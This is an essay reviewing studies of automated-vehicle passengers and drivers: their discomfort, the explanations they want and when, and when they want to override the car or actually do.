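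In this on-road Wizard-of-Oz study, an experimenter in the back seat simulated only the displays, operating lights that seemed to respond automatically to the driver or the traffic. The first display showed how attentive the driver was, and the second showed whether the distance to the car ahead was safe. The third added a button to the distance display, which let the passenger turn green lights orange to signal to the driver that the gap felt too small. The fourth ride had no display. Each ride included seven situations, some of which the team staged with a second car, and passengers rated each situation from 0 to 15.

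Lane changes caused the most discomfort, while joining the motorway and approaching a slower vehicle caused the least. The passengers also rated possible reasons for their discomfort, and their inability to do anything troubled them more than the driver's possible failings. In situations they found moderately uncomfortable without a display, the average rating was 9.1 for feeling exposed, 5.5 for doubt about whether the driver had judged the situation correctly, and 3.5 for doubt about where his attention was.

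None of the displays significantly reduced discomfort across all the situations that had caused any. The researchers sorted the situations by how uncomfortable each had been on the ride without a display. Where discomfort had been moderate, the attention display lowered it from 7.9 to 5.8 on average, and where it had been extreme, from 13.7 to 7.4. Where passengers had felt little or no discomfort, their discomfort ratings rose slightly with all of the displays.

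Some of this pattern would appear even if the displays did nothing, because unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). But that does not easily explain why the attention display did better than the distance display in the same situations. Eighteen of the 19 passengers also ranked a ride with some display as the most comfortable. However, the attention display always showed green in the test situations, so the study measured the effect of good news. A display that revealed a distracted driver might well have made passengers less comfortable.

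Several complaints from Delft don't depend on automation, because people with a human driver also felt uneasy about lane changes, wondered whether the driver had judged a situation correctly, and felt unable to act. The experts in the workshop likewise listed lack of control and lack of privacy as discomforts of taxis, buses and trains before they discussed automated vehicles.

Other worries apply only when a machine is driving. Delft passengers wondered whether the vehicle's sensors would detect a cyclist and whether someone could hack it. The experts added poor communication with the vehicle and having no driver who might protect a passenger from a threatening stranger. One expert observed that a human driver normally doesn't intend to crash, but people may not feel sure that the same is true of an algorithm.

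Neither road study measured how much discomfort the belief in automation adds. On the German motorway, passengers thought a person was driving, but adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance automatically, was on for most of the ride. Nobody told them that the driver had instructions to use it, so some of the discomfort they blamed on a person was a reaction to a machine's driving. The Delft passengers believed the vehicle was driving itself, so they attributed a person's driving to a machine.

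To isolate the effect of believing that a vehicle drives itself, researchers could use the same van, driver and route, and tell half the passengers that the van drives itself and the other half that a person is driving. The Delft ride included a small version of this comparison. It began and ended with a stretch labelled as manual driving, and interviewers asked passengers whether they had noticed a difference. But these stretches were short, always on the university campus, and in the same order for every passenger. The published themes do not cover the passengers' answers.

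## What do passengers want explained, and at what moment?

Fourteen of the 27 passengers in the Delft van wanted to understand its decisions, but that could mean wanting any of several explanations. An automated car following a cyclist along a narrow road, for example, could tell its passenger at least five things.

| What the explanation covers | Example |
|---|---|
| What the car perceives | "Cyclist ahead" |
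| What it is doing | "Slowing down" |
| Why it is doing it | "Keeping a safe distance from the cyclist" |
| What it will do next | "Overtaking after the bridge" |
| Why it is not doing something else | "Not overtaking yet because a car is coming" |

The passenger can feel the car slow down, so a message about it adds little unless she was absorbed in her phone. From "Cyclist ahead" she learns that the car has detected the cyclist, but she has to infer that this is why it slowed. Researchers call the explanation about overtaking contrastive, because it compares what the car does with an alternative. It helps only if she was wondering why the car stays behind, which the car usually cannot detect. Contrastive explanations therefore work better in a system that answers passengers' questions than in one that offers explanations unprompted.

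Timing also depends on who starts the exchange. An unprompted explanation can come before the car brakes, but one the passenger asks for nearly always comes afterwards, because she has to notice something before she can ask about it.

### What passengers asked about on ordinary drives

The most direct record of passengers' questions comes from an on-road Wizard-of-Oz study at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took 29 people, one at a time, on a 14.8 km drive of about half an hour on city streets and faster roads. A half-mirror hid the driver. The researchers told passengers that the law required a driver on board, who would take control only before and after the test route. Passengers could read, snack or use their phones. Whenever they wanted to know more about the car's decisions, they said "now" and described the explanation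 they wanted.

Passengers asked for an explanation 4.5 times on average, or about once every seven minutes. But two never asked, while four asked more than ten times, one of them 19 times. A car that gave everyone the same number of explanations would annoy some passengers and leave others without explanations they wanted.

About half of the requests were only for what the car was doing, and the other half were for both the action and the reason. Nobody wanted a reason alone. Passengers asked most often about stopping (30% of the actions they asked about), followed by slowing down (23%), turning (17%) and changing lanes (14%). They often wanted a reason when the car changed speed, and the reason was typically a traffic light or the traffic ahead. They seldom wanted one for a turn or a lane change. This may be because a turn looks like part of the route, whereas a stop could mean a red light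 or a fault.

The mirror may have led passengers to ask some of these questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may have limited what passengers could see and how well they followed the drive, and a passenger who cannot see the traffic light has more reason to ask about it. The researchers in the back seat also asked follow-up questions when a request was unclear, which may have prompted some passengers to add a reason. The study recorded only what people wanted, so it does not show whether an answer would have helped them.

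Passengers made more requests per hour while relaxing or looking out of the window than while reading or using their phones. The researchers counted a passenger as looking out only if she did so before, during and after the request, because a strange manoeuvre might itself make someone look up. They suggest that people ask more when they are already following the drive to some extent.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, looked for automation surprise, an aviation term for moments when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. In their Wizard-of-Oz study, 20 licensed drivers rode twice over a 17 km motorway route near Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. The researchers hid the driver and asked participants to imagine that the car was highly automated. Participants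 watched funny animal videos on a tablet, and a screen on the partition showed the road ahead. The driver followed a script that included changing lanes, overtaking and braking suddenly near a speed camera. The car gave no explanations, because the researchers wanted to learn what people would want explained before anyone designed a display.

Passengers were surprised even though nothing dangerous happened. One did not understand why the car braked hard when there was no other car in front. Another noticed a slow vehicle ahead and expected the car to overtake it, but it did not. A third looked up, realised that the car was somewhere new, and felt "overwhelmed" at having been so disengaged.

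Dong and colleagues observe that people who watched the road understood the situation better but also formed their own view of what the car should do, and so noticed when it did something else. Passengers therefore sometimes want an explanation because they have understood the traffic, as did the passenger who expected the car to overtake.

### Does giving a reason help?

In the German Aerospace Center's on-road Wizard-of-Oz study, 19 of the 37 passengers saw a reason as well as an error notice when the Passat halted and when it took its detour. For the detour, the display reported a problem with a bus driving in front and a change of route. Afterwards, the passengers who had seen reasons agreed more strongly than the others that the display had helped them understand the car. They also reported that the lack of information had made them feel less insecure and that they had wanted less additional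 information. These differences were statistically significant for the halt, the detour and the drive as a whole.

Passengers' ratings during the ride, given on a slider from 1 (unpleasant) to 10 (pleasant), are less clear. The halt lowered the ratings, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found no significant difference between passengers who saw a reason for it and those who did not, so there is no sign that the reason made the halt less unpleasant. Among those who saw a reason, the average rose from 8.90 before the halt to 9.23 just before the detour, while among the others it fell from 9.21 to 8.81. The researchers conclude that the reason helped people recover, but both changes are less than half a point, and recording failures had removed several people from the sample. They also report a significant difference between the groups during the detour, but the printed test statistic (χ² =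 0.54 with one degree of freedom) is far too small to be significant.

Two features of the design make even the clearer results hard to interpret. Ten of the 19 passengers who saw reasons were women, compared with one of the 18 who did not, so the groups differed in gender as well as in what they read. Both groups also saw an error notice. A notice without a reason may worry people more than a stop with no message, in which case the reason only relieved worry that the notice had caused. A third group that saw no notice would have shown whether this happened.

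The reason given for the halt was also false, since the car was not synchronising any GPS data. Passengers who read it still reported understanding the car better. The questionnaire therefore measured the feeling of understanding, which a plausible explanation can produce whether or not it is true.

In written comments, some passengers in both groups said they had wanted to know during the halt whether they had to do anything, which none of the five kinds of explanation covers. No action was needed, but neither display showed this. Passengers who had been given reasons tended to ask next for information about the whole trip, such as the current route and the time. One passenger suggested a "further information" button, so that those who wanted the background could get it without everyone else having to see it.

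In a driving-simulator experiment by Koo and others (2015), participants drove a car that could brake automatically, and a voice announced what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it than with the action alone. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) points out that every message in this experiment came before the car acted. It adds that, across several such experiments, explanations have not always increased trust or made people like automated vehicles more.

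Koo's participants were still responsible for driving, so they might have had to act on "Obstacle ahead", whereas a passenger would not. This may be why so many of the Korean passengers were content to know what the car was doing. *When2Talk* (2026), however, concludes in its overview of earlier work that reasons can improve understanding and trust more than descriptions of the action alone. Both can be true, because people do not necessarily ask for the information that would help them most.

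### Before, during or after the event

Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, by Haspiel and others and by Du and others, in which people trusted an automated vehicle more when it explained an action beforehand than when it did so afterwards. A passenger who is told that the car is about to brake can expect it, instead of learning the reason after being frightened. But a car can announce only what it has already planned. It can announce a motorway exit well in advance, but if a child runs into the road, it has to brake before a passenger could hear a full sentence.

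An advance warning can distract passengers if it doesn't indicate what is coming. On one of the two Eindhoven rides, participants wore a wristband that vibrated for one second shortly before certain manoeuvres, so they knew that something would follow but not what. One participant spent most of the ride watching the road, not knowing when the next warning would come. Another felt more distracted but also more confident. A third was not fond of "the constant report from the car". An experimenter triggered the vibrations by hand to help participants notice and remember moments for the interview. The vibrations were not meant as a finished warning system, but the reactions still show how passengers can respond to a warning without an explanation.

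Passengers also differ in how much they look around, so the same warning may interrupt one passenger's video and tell another what she has just seen. Participants in Eindhoven spent between 0.4% and 66% of a ride looking around for more than a moment at a time, and those who looked around a lot on one ride tended to do so on the other.

One way to limit interruptions is to explain only certain events. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) recommends alerting drivers when the car starts to carry out a decision, when driving conditions change substantially, when the driver needs to take over, and when a sensor fails. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues collected ratings for 1,103 short driving videos to examine how the need for an explanation varied with the situation and the type of driver. The study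 did not use a real car or a Wizard-of-Oz setup. Later papers cite it as evidence that people want explanations mainly in emergencies and near-crashes, but people watching a video may see less need to explain an ordinary stop than passengers who have just felt it.

*What and When to Explain* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier study from the laboratory behind TimelyTale. It used real vehicles and mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the surroundings. The study compared displays of what the vehicle perceived, what it was attending to, or both, shown either all the time or only in risky situations. According to *Incorporating Explanations*, a "wizard experimenter" took part, which would make this an on-road Wizard-of-Oz study, although the 2023 paper's abstract mentions actual vehicles but not a wizard.

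A display showing what the vehicle perceived improved passengers' trust, feeling of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load, even though it gave no reasons. The researchers are more cautious about timing, concluding that a car could use the estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed by information. *Incorporating Explanations* reports this as a general preference for explanations in risky situations over continuous explanations, a stronger claim than the researchers make in their abstract.

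Flohr, Valiyaveettil and colleagues (2023), in *Prototyping Autonomous Vehicle Windshields with AR and Real-Time Object Detection Visualization*, also explored displays of this kind in an on-road Wizard-of-Oz study. Augmented reality on the windshield showed passengers what object-detection software had recognised. Passengers' reactions to a set-up like this need careful interpretation, because software detects the objects but a person drives. If the software misses a cyclist whom the wizard has seen, the car will brake for something the display leaves out. Passengers might then distrust the car even though it was driven sensibly.

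Kim and colleagues trained models on the TimelyTale recordings to recognise when a passenger wants an explanation. The best model used the car's movements and the passenger's pulse and skin response, and scored 86% on a measure where guessing would give 50%. Without the bodily signals, the best score was about 85%, so passengers might not need to wear a sensor. These scores probably overstate how well the models would work in practice. The researchers kept the data from each request together, but different requests by the same passenger could appear in both the training and test data. They also labelled the five seconds before and the five seconds after each request as times when the passenger needed an explanation. A model can therefore score well partly by detecting that someone has just spoken, which wouldn't help a car offer an explanation before the passenger asks.

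### Information on request

Blind and low-vision passengers argued most forcefully for explanations on request. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* reports on 16 of them, with an average age of 56, who rode for about 50 minutes in groups of up to three. In this on-road Wizard-of-Oz study, the passengers knew that a human was driving, but the driver did not speak to them, and they discussed what they would want if the vehicle drove itself.

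One participant wanted to be able to ask "what just happened?" if the car braked hard. Another recalled how much it helped on one ride when a sighted companion told him that someone had pulled out in front of them. The researchers think explanations matter more in a driverless car than in a taxi, because a passenger who feels an unexplained jolt has no driver to blame and may lose confidence in the whole system.

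However, participants did not want a running commentary. One said it would cause "stress and anxiety". Another imagined the car announcing a bicycle behind it and found this almost mocking, since he could not see the bicycle. A third asked why the car would tell her anything she could not act on. A few did enjoy hearing about their surroundings, and one suggested a "tourist mode" that passengers could switch on.

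Some participants also wanted information without having to ask for it. One wanted the car to announce each turn and motorway exit. Others wanted to hear about delays and detours while they could still choose another route, and they couldn't ask about a detour they didn't know about. The researchers recommend that the car automatically give passengers information they can act on and provide the rest on request.

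This seems to contradict the 2023 road study, in which passengers liked displays of what the vehicle perceived. The results probably differ because a sighted passenger can check the display against the street. When she sees a cyclist and the screen marks him, she knows the car has detected him too. A blind passenger cannot make that comparison, so the same information gives her something to worry about without reassuring her that the car has dealt with it.

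No one in the focus groups used a working explanation system, so participants may have underestimated how much they would want to hear when alone in a driverless car. They all came from one city and had lived with their sight loss for some time. Still, their distinction between information they could use and information they could only listen to also applies to sighted passengers. Those in the Passat who wondered whether they had to do something wanted information they could use.

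### When more detail makes things worse

A group at Oxford tested whether more detailed explanations can make passengers more anxious, using spoken explanations in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) distinguishes "abstract" explanations, which conceal some details of the situation, from "specific" ones, which include them. For instance, "stopping because of an obstacle" would be abstract, and "stopping because of a van turning left" would be specific. Specific explanations can reveal errors that abstract ones hide, such as the car mistaking a bus for a van.

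Omeiza, Bhattacharyya, Jirotka and their co-authors (2025) later gave 39 people explanations from a simulated vehicle whose perception sometimes failed. Participants became more anxious when specific explanations exposed the errors. The researchers concluded that passengers prefer clear, specific explanations if the vehicle perceives its surroundings accurately.

A car's poor perception is not a good reason to keep its messages vague, because the passenger's anxiety is justified if the car really does confuse vans with buses. Kim and colleagues argue that explanations should aim at trust that matches what the vehicle can do, which sometimes means lower trust. But a passenger who has no controls has little way to act on her anxiety during the ride, and mistaking a van for a bus may make no difference to how the car should drive. The information is most useful before she gets in, when she can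 still decide to travel another way. A company that wants calm passengers has an incentive to prefer vague messages, so comfort ratings alone are a poor guide to how specific explanations should be.

In a simulated driving study with 232 participants, Kaufman and others (2025) found that wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving even though the driving was identical. Lower ratings are reasonable if the explanation reflects how the car made its decision. For example, if the explanation for stopping is a red light but the light is green, the car may have stopped at the right moment by luck. Lower ratings are less reasonable if separate software writes the explanations, because the error may then come from that software while the driving software works well. Kim and colleagues propose such a system, in which one model chooses when to explain and another, trained on images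 and language, writes the message.

The Passat passengers, by contrast, readily accepted an invented reason for the halt. They could not check whether the car was synchronising its GPS data, whereas people can see whether a light is red. Together, the two studies suggest that passengers react badly to a wrong explanation if they can detect the error, but otherwise find it reassuring. If so, designers who choose the explanations passengers like most will end up favouring claims that are hard to check.

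More information can also impair performance without making anyone anxious. In Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a driving-simulator study with 39 people, drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to road hazards. A slower response matters at Level 3, where the driver may have to take over. For a passenger in a Level 4 car, the harm is smaller, usually an interrupted book or film.

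The kind of information probably matters more than the amount. In *AR4CAD*, Müller, Colley and colleagues (2022) used augmented reality to show 18 people different kinds of information in a driving simulator. Their trust depended heavily on seeing the car's driving decisions and the other road users, and less on details about the location. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the requests in the Korean car, which were mostly about what the car was doing and how it was responding to traffic.

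### Wanting information and understanding the car

Researchers can measure the value of an explanation by whether people want it, whether they feel they understand the car better, or whether they actually do. The last requires a test of what people know. *Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) included such a test in a simulation of highly automated driving. A windshield display that explained what the car perceived and what it had decided improved people's scores on a test of what was going on around the car, and their ratings of their own awareness. The Stanford riders who guessed the next manoeuvre from a tilting floor took a simple test of the same sort on a real road. The evidence about explanations from the German, Korean, Dutch and Australian road studies consists only of ratings, requests and remarks.

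Passengers may rarely think to ask for the explanations that teach them most. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, concludes from a 2021 experiment by Omeiza and others that contrastive explanations (why the car did one thing rather than another) improve understanding most. TimelyTale's published categories of requests include none about why the car had not done something else. That is weak evidence that passengers had no such questions, because the researchers started with a coding scheme of actions and their reasons, and in their instructions they asked people about the car's decisions. The Eindhoven passenger who expected the car to overtake had this kind of question, but it emerged only because the researchers there asked about surprises.

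Testing understanding is harder in a Wizard-of-Oz study than in a simulator, because there is no automated driver to understand. The wizard brakes for his own reasons, while the display shows reasons that a researcher wrote in advance. Researchers can get around this by having the wizard follow a fixed rule, such as always waiting behind a cyclist when the lane is narrow and always overtaking when it is wide. Some passengers would hear what the car was doing, others why, and others why it was not overtaking. At the next cyclist, a researcher could ask each passenger what the car was about to do and compare the answers with the rule. These predictions would show which explanation had helped passengers learn how the car behaved, whereas their ratings would show only which one they liked.

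## When do people want to take control of an automated vehicle, and when do they do it?

Five passengers in the Delft van said an override button would have made them more comfortable, but they might not have pressed it. Wanting a control, saying one would use it in a certain situation, reaching for it when that situation arises and using it are separate steps, and some people stop at each one. A passenger may be glad to have a brake pedal she never touches, and a driver may move his hands towards the wheel, then lower them when he sees the car slowing down.

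Interviews are good for learning which controls people want, and surveys are good for learning what they expect to do. To learn what people actually do, researchers need video of their hands and feet or a log of pedal and button presses. A log can still be misleading, because a driver can switch off the automation by pressing a pedal accidentally.

Interventions also take several forms, which demand different things of the person.

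| Form | What the person must do | What the vehicle does next |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the wheel | Steer, knowing where the other traffic is | Gives up the steering, and usually the rest of the driving |
| Braking | Press a pedal | Slows down, and often switches the automation off |
| Stopping the trip | Press a button or speak | Finds a place to stop |
| Changing a manoeuvre or the driving style | Say or select what should be different | Goes on driving, but differently |

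A passenger in a driverless taxi without a steering wheel or pedals can only stop the trip or ask for a change. Where there are pedals, braking is the hardest way of taking control to interpret. If pressing the brake switches the automation off, a driver who only wanted to go a little slower ends up doing all the driving, and her braking is logged as a takeover.

### A box on the test track

Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) observed which drivers reached for the controls and which used them in *Do you trust me?*, a Wizard-of-Oz study in Virginia. Thirty-six drivers aged 30 to 75 sat at the wheel of a Ford Edge while a wizard drove from the back seat. They spent about two hours on public roads, switching 20 times between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The researchers told the drivers that at Level 3 they did not need to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel.

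The last part took place on a closed test track. Another car pulled out and drove two seconds ahead at about 72 km/h, blocking the view of a cardboard box in the lane. About 78 m before the box, some participants' cars braked to a stop while the car in front swerved, and the others' steered around the box while the car in front braked. The researchers planned both manoeuvres at about 0.3 g (roughly 3 m/s²), which is firm but well within what a car can handle. Participants did not have to do anything.

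Two of the 36 drivers had no usable video. The other 34 behaved as follows.

| What the driver did | Car braked (16 drivers) | Car steered (18 drivers) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached for the steering wheel | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Switched off the automation with the brake pedal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reached for or pressed the cancel button | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer drivers reached for the brake than for the wheel, although the foot camera was misaligned for three drivers. The researchers classed 13 drivers as ready to intervene because they had a hand on the wheel or a foot on the brake before the manoeuvre, or reached for either during it. The other 21 neither touched nor reached for the controls.

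The driver who intervened while the car was braking steered into the next lane and then stopped, perhaps copying the car in front. The driver who intervened during the steering manoeuvre braked when the car was already changing lanes, but did not steer until the lane change was complete. Until then, the wizard presumably kept steering. Britten and colleagues judge both interventions safe, but an automated car that stopped steering as soon as the driver braked might briefly have had nobody steering it.

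Nobody used the cancel button. The researchers acknowledge that this was probably because the training had emphasised the brake pedal. How the drivers intervened therefore reflects what they had learned, and not necessarily which control they would have preferred.

### Was it trust or too little time?

Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the car enough not to take over. They infer this from earlier studies in which people with more trust in automation took longer to take over or did not act at all. They did not ask their own participants about trust.

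The drivers who did not intervene had time to press a pedal. On average, the steering manoeuvre lasted 5.0 seconds and the braking manoeuvre 7.7 seconds, and the two drivers who intervened pressed the brake 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre started. The paper gives the gap to the box as 1.5 seconds when the manoeuvre began, which would suggest the drivers had no time to act, but this figure seems too low. At 20 m/s a car takes almost four seconds to cover 78 m, and it could not have stopped within the 30 m that a gap of 1.5 seconds implies.

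Earlier simulator results also make it less likely that so few people intervened simply because they lacked time. Britten and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which drivers had much shorter gaps, yet intervened in 16% to 26% of critical braking manoeuvres. The comparison is loose, because two interventions among 34 people are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 20%.

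Drivers need time to decide that the car is wrong, as well as time to press a pedal. Twelve of the 34 drivers were looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre began, and none of them intervened, though three reached for the wheel. After three seconds of braking at 0.3 g, the car would have slowed from 72 to about 40 km/h. A driver who needed those three seconds to look up and understand the situation would have seen the car already slowing for the box. She might not have intervened because she had nothing to correct, regardless of how much she had trusted the car before.

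The participants also knew that a person in the back seat had a second set of controls. The researchers had told them that this person could take over for safety and "augment" the automation, although the participant was the primary driver. They had also said that the test track would let participants experience everything the system could do. A sudden manoeuvre there was less surprising than it would have been on a public road, and perhaps looked like part of the demonstration.

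Drivers sometimes fail to act even when they need to. In Level 2 studies that Britten and colleagues cite, some people hit an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They may have trusted the car too much or understood too late that it would not stop. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each driver immediately afterwards what they had noticed and whether they had considered stepping in. They could also stage a slower manoeuvre that gives everyone time to decide.

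### Knowing which mode is on

Drivers cannot judge when to step in unless they know what the car is doing and what it leaves to them. Researchers call this knowledge mode awareness. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) studied it with 16 drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg. The Wizard-of-Oz study lasted about 45 minutes. Participants could drive the Volvo XC90 manually or use its Level 2 assistance. On certain stretches they could also switch to Level 3, and a hidden driver in the back then took over.

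At Level 2, the 16 drivers had to supervise the car and keep their hands on the wheel, but five of them took their hands off, on a total of 11 occasions. The Level 2 system could stop steering but keep controlling the speed when it did not detect the lane markings. A driver who believed that Level 3 was on would have had no reason to watch for that.

Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, two of them the whole time. One said they were "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems". A driver who is still learning how the systems differ may take control when the car doesn't need help.

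Not all of these cases involved confusion. On two of the 11 occasions at Level 2, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, as if to test whether the car would steer. Other drivers may have known which mode was on but kept a habit from Level 3. Drivers can also hold the wheel at Level 3 out of distrust rather than confusion. Video of a driver's hands is not enough to establish what the driver believed, so the researchers also asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

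Some interventions were accidental. Three drivers switched off Level 2 six times by pressing the brake or the accelerator, and did not understand why it had gone off. In a log of pedal presses, these would look like decisions to take control. In three other observations, drivers were unsure which mode they were in after the first request to take over from Level 3. Two of them had expected the car to go back to Level 2, but it had returned to manual driving. A driver who makes this mistake is already driving without knowing it, so she isn't deciding whether to intervene.

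Drivers also made 19 attempts to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. The paper's text attributes these attempts to four drivers, but its table lists 15 drivers, so it is unclear how common the mistake was.

Better displays might help. Each participant used two versions, one with a large picture of a hand on the steering wheel during Level 2 and one with a small icon. Drivers took their hands off the wheel four times with the picture and seven times with the icon, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the display made the difference. Attempts to switch on Level 3 differed more, 16 to 3, but the researchers do not attribute that difference to the displays. Since a few drivers repeated the same errors, neither comparison is strong evidence about the displays. The researchers mainly argue that a display cannot fully solve a problem caused by putting several modes, with different duties,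 in one car.

For safety, the researchers had told participants to leave Level 3 only by holding down two buttons, and not to use the brake or steering wheel. The study therefore shows how people misjudge their role, but not how they would override a Level 3 car if they could use any control.

### What drivers say they would do

For *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) at Uppsala University first held a small design workshop in which participants looked at pictures on a flip chart and imagined sitting in the driver's seat. In one story, the car was on a busy highway when another car cut in from the right. In the other, it was on an empty suburban street when it suddenly slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason. A school then came into view from behind some trees.

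For each scene, participants chose the highest SAE level, from 0 to 3, that they would be comfortable with. They also designed two displays for the car. One resembled an ordinary satnav, and its supporters wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency. The other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next. Its supporters wanted to be able to check at any moment how the car was interpreting the situation.

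The researchers then used both stories and both displays in an online survey of 206 licensed drivers, which *Information vs situation* (2025) reports in full. Half of the drivers saw the simple display and half the detailed one. After each scene, the researchers asked "What do you do?" and offered a list of actions, whereas in the workshop they had asked for an acceptable SAE level. They then converted the actions into levels. Doing nothing or checking a phone counted as Level 3, watching the road as Level 2, putting one's hands on the wheel as Level 1, and taking over as Level 0. If someone chose several actions, the researchers averaged the corresponding levels.

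SAE levels describe how a vehicle works, so a Level 3 car is still Level 3 when its driver watches the road. The score in *Information vs situation* (2025) is best read as a measure of how much people said they would leave to the car. It combines several steps, including preparation, such as putting one's hands on the wheel, and overriding the car by taking over.

The scene had a much larger effect on this score than the display did. In every scene, drivers would leave much less to the car on the highway than in the suburb. On the highway, the score fell from one scene to the next, even though the car dealt with the danger by braking.

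The detailed display raised trust in the second and third highway scenes, but made no significant difference to what people said they would do in any of the three. It changed their choices only when the car slowed down in the empty street, where drivers with the simple display said they would take back more control than those with the detailed one. This is probably because everyone could see the car cutting in on the highway, but nothing visible in the street explained the slowdown. Information may therefore reduce the wish to step in mainly when people can't see why the car is doing what it does.

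Trust and comfort recovered once the school was visible, but people still gave the car less control than they had at the start. Perhaps seeing the school explained the slowdown but also gave them a new reason to be careful. One participant wanted to make sure the safety of everyone in the school zone was a priority. So a driver can accept the car's decision and still want to be ready to act.

Trust was also more consistent between the two stories than the amount of control people left to the car. The correlation between the stories was 0.62 for trust and 0.34 for control, where 1 would be a perfect match. A general questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor guide to what someone would do in a particular street.

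A handful of participants added comments, which illustrate the difference between wanting to be able to take over and intending to do it. One wrote that the car was doing what it should, but that they "would be happier that I can take over if necessary". Another wrote "I feel safe, but i prefer to take over". A third, who had chosen to take over, complained that 20 km/h was too slow. That driver objected to the car's caution, so a safer system would not have removed the wish to override it.

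People gave all these answers in response to still pictures and a written story. They only had to say whether they would take over, while a driver on a highway has to find the wheel, check the traffic and steer.

### Wanting to step in and doing it

The clearest comparison of what drivers want to do with what they do comes from a driving simulator study at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. In *何が条件付き自動運転への介入をドライバーに決断させるのか?* ("What makes drivers decide to intervene in conditionally automated driving?"), Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied interventions that the car had not requested. A Level 3 car drove at 40 km/h along a two-lane street and had to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle. Each of the 23 participants experienced 12 versions of this situation, for a total of 276 overtakings.

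The car could handle all of them by itself, but the participants did not know this. The researchers told them that the car would never ask them to take over, and that they could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it. After each version, participants reported whether they had intervened or wanted to.

| Answer | Overtakings |
|---|---|
| "I intervened" | 57 |
| "I wanted to intervene" | 108 |
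| "I did not want to intervene" | 110 |
| "I do not know" | 1 |

Assuming everyone who intervened also wanted to, participants wanted to step in on 165 occasions, nearly three times as often as they actually did. Counting only interventions would therefore have missed most of the times they wanted to.

Participants overrode the car by braking and taking the wheel. More than half of the interventions came while the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, and another 32% came as it moved into the opposite lane. In the same situation, some people stepped in because they thought the car was too far from the stopped vehicle, and others because they thought it was too close.

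The gap in the oncoming traffic had the greatest effect on how often participants intervened. When the oncoming lane was clear, the car overtook without stopping, and participants intervened in 8 of 92 overtakings. When oncoming vehicles were close together, the car stopped and waited, and participants intervened in 15 of 92. When the next vehicle was still about 266 m away, participants intervened in 34 of 92. The car also waited in this case, because using the gap would have meant overtaking at a steady 40 km/h, which could have been dangerous.

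Muslim and colleagues attribute this to safety concerns, especially doubts about whether the car had detected the distant vehicle. They conclude that drivers wanted to carry out the same manoeuvre themselves because the car's way of doing it felt unsafe, and were not stepping in to perform one that the system had classified as unsafe.

But impatience could explain part of the pattern. Some participants said they would take over when the car was too slow or too cautious. In the distant-vehicle situations, drivers who took over completed the overtaking significantly faster than the car did. Some of them may have taken gaps that the car had not taken. The survey respondent who found 20 km/h too slow had a similar objection, and in both cases the reason for the car's caution was hard to see.

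The participants were all researchers at the institute, and all but one were men. They had background knowledge that ordinary drivers lack, and being asked repeatedly about stepping in kept the possibility in their minds. They overrode the car in a fifth of the overtakings, yet their average trust in automated vehicles rose from 3.69 before the experiment to 4.56 afterwards. If people can override a car and still come away trusting it more, then inaction on the Virginia test track is not a reliable sign of trust either.

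### Buttons for people who are not driving

Passengers without a steering wheel need another way to intervene. Avgousti tested two buttons with 36 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a Level 5 car for *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The "inform" button signalled that the passenger saw a reason for caution and made the car drive more slowly for seven seconds. It could also get a stationary car moving slowly. The "intervene" button overrode the car's decision, stopping it if it was driving or making it continue if it was stopping.

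Everyone took three rides in the same order, first without buttons or explanations, then with buttons only, and then with both. Avgousti logged button presses and measured trust only for the third ride. The thesis has no matching figures for a ride without buttons, so it cannot show whether having them raised trust or changed how people behaved.

Instead, Avgousti compared the 17 people who spoke positively of the buttons with the other 19. Those who liked the buttons rated their trust higher, at 5.03 out of 7 on average against 4.35, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They also pressed the buttons less often, 6.18 times on average against 8.52, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). The buttons may not have caused the difference in trust, since people who already trusted the car may have been more inclined to like everything about it.

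Participants who heard explanations during the third ride pressed the buttons about once more on average than those who read them, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

One participant reported hardly using the option to intervene, but said it "gave me peace of mind". That fits the Delft van passengers' idea that a button could be comforting even if nobody pressed it. Yet participants pressed the buttons about seven times in ten minutes on average, which is high for people who could leave everything to the car. The simulator probably encouraged this, because the car ignored traffic lights and speed limits and had no indicators. Avgousti had also asked participants to press the buttons as often as they could on the second ride, to learn how they worked.

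The count of button presses also combines two forms of intervention, "inform" and "intervene", although asking the car to be careful is quite different from overriding it. Participants did not always know which they were doing, and one was "sometimes unsure if pressing a button would really change anything". Passengers at Level 5 have no modes to confuse, but they can still misjudge what a control does.

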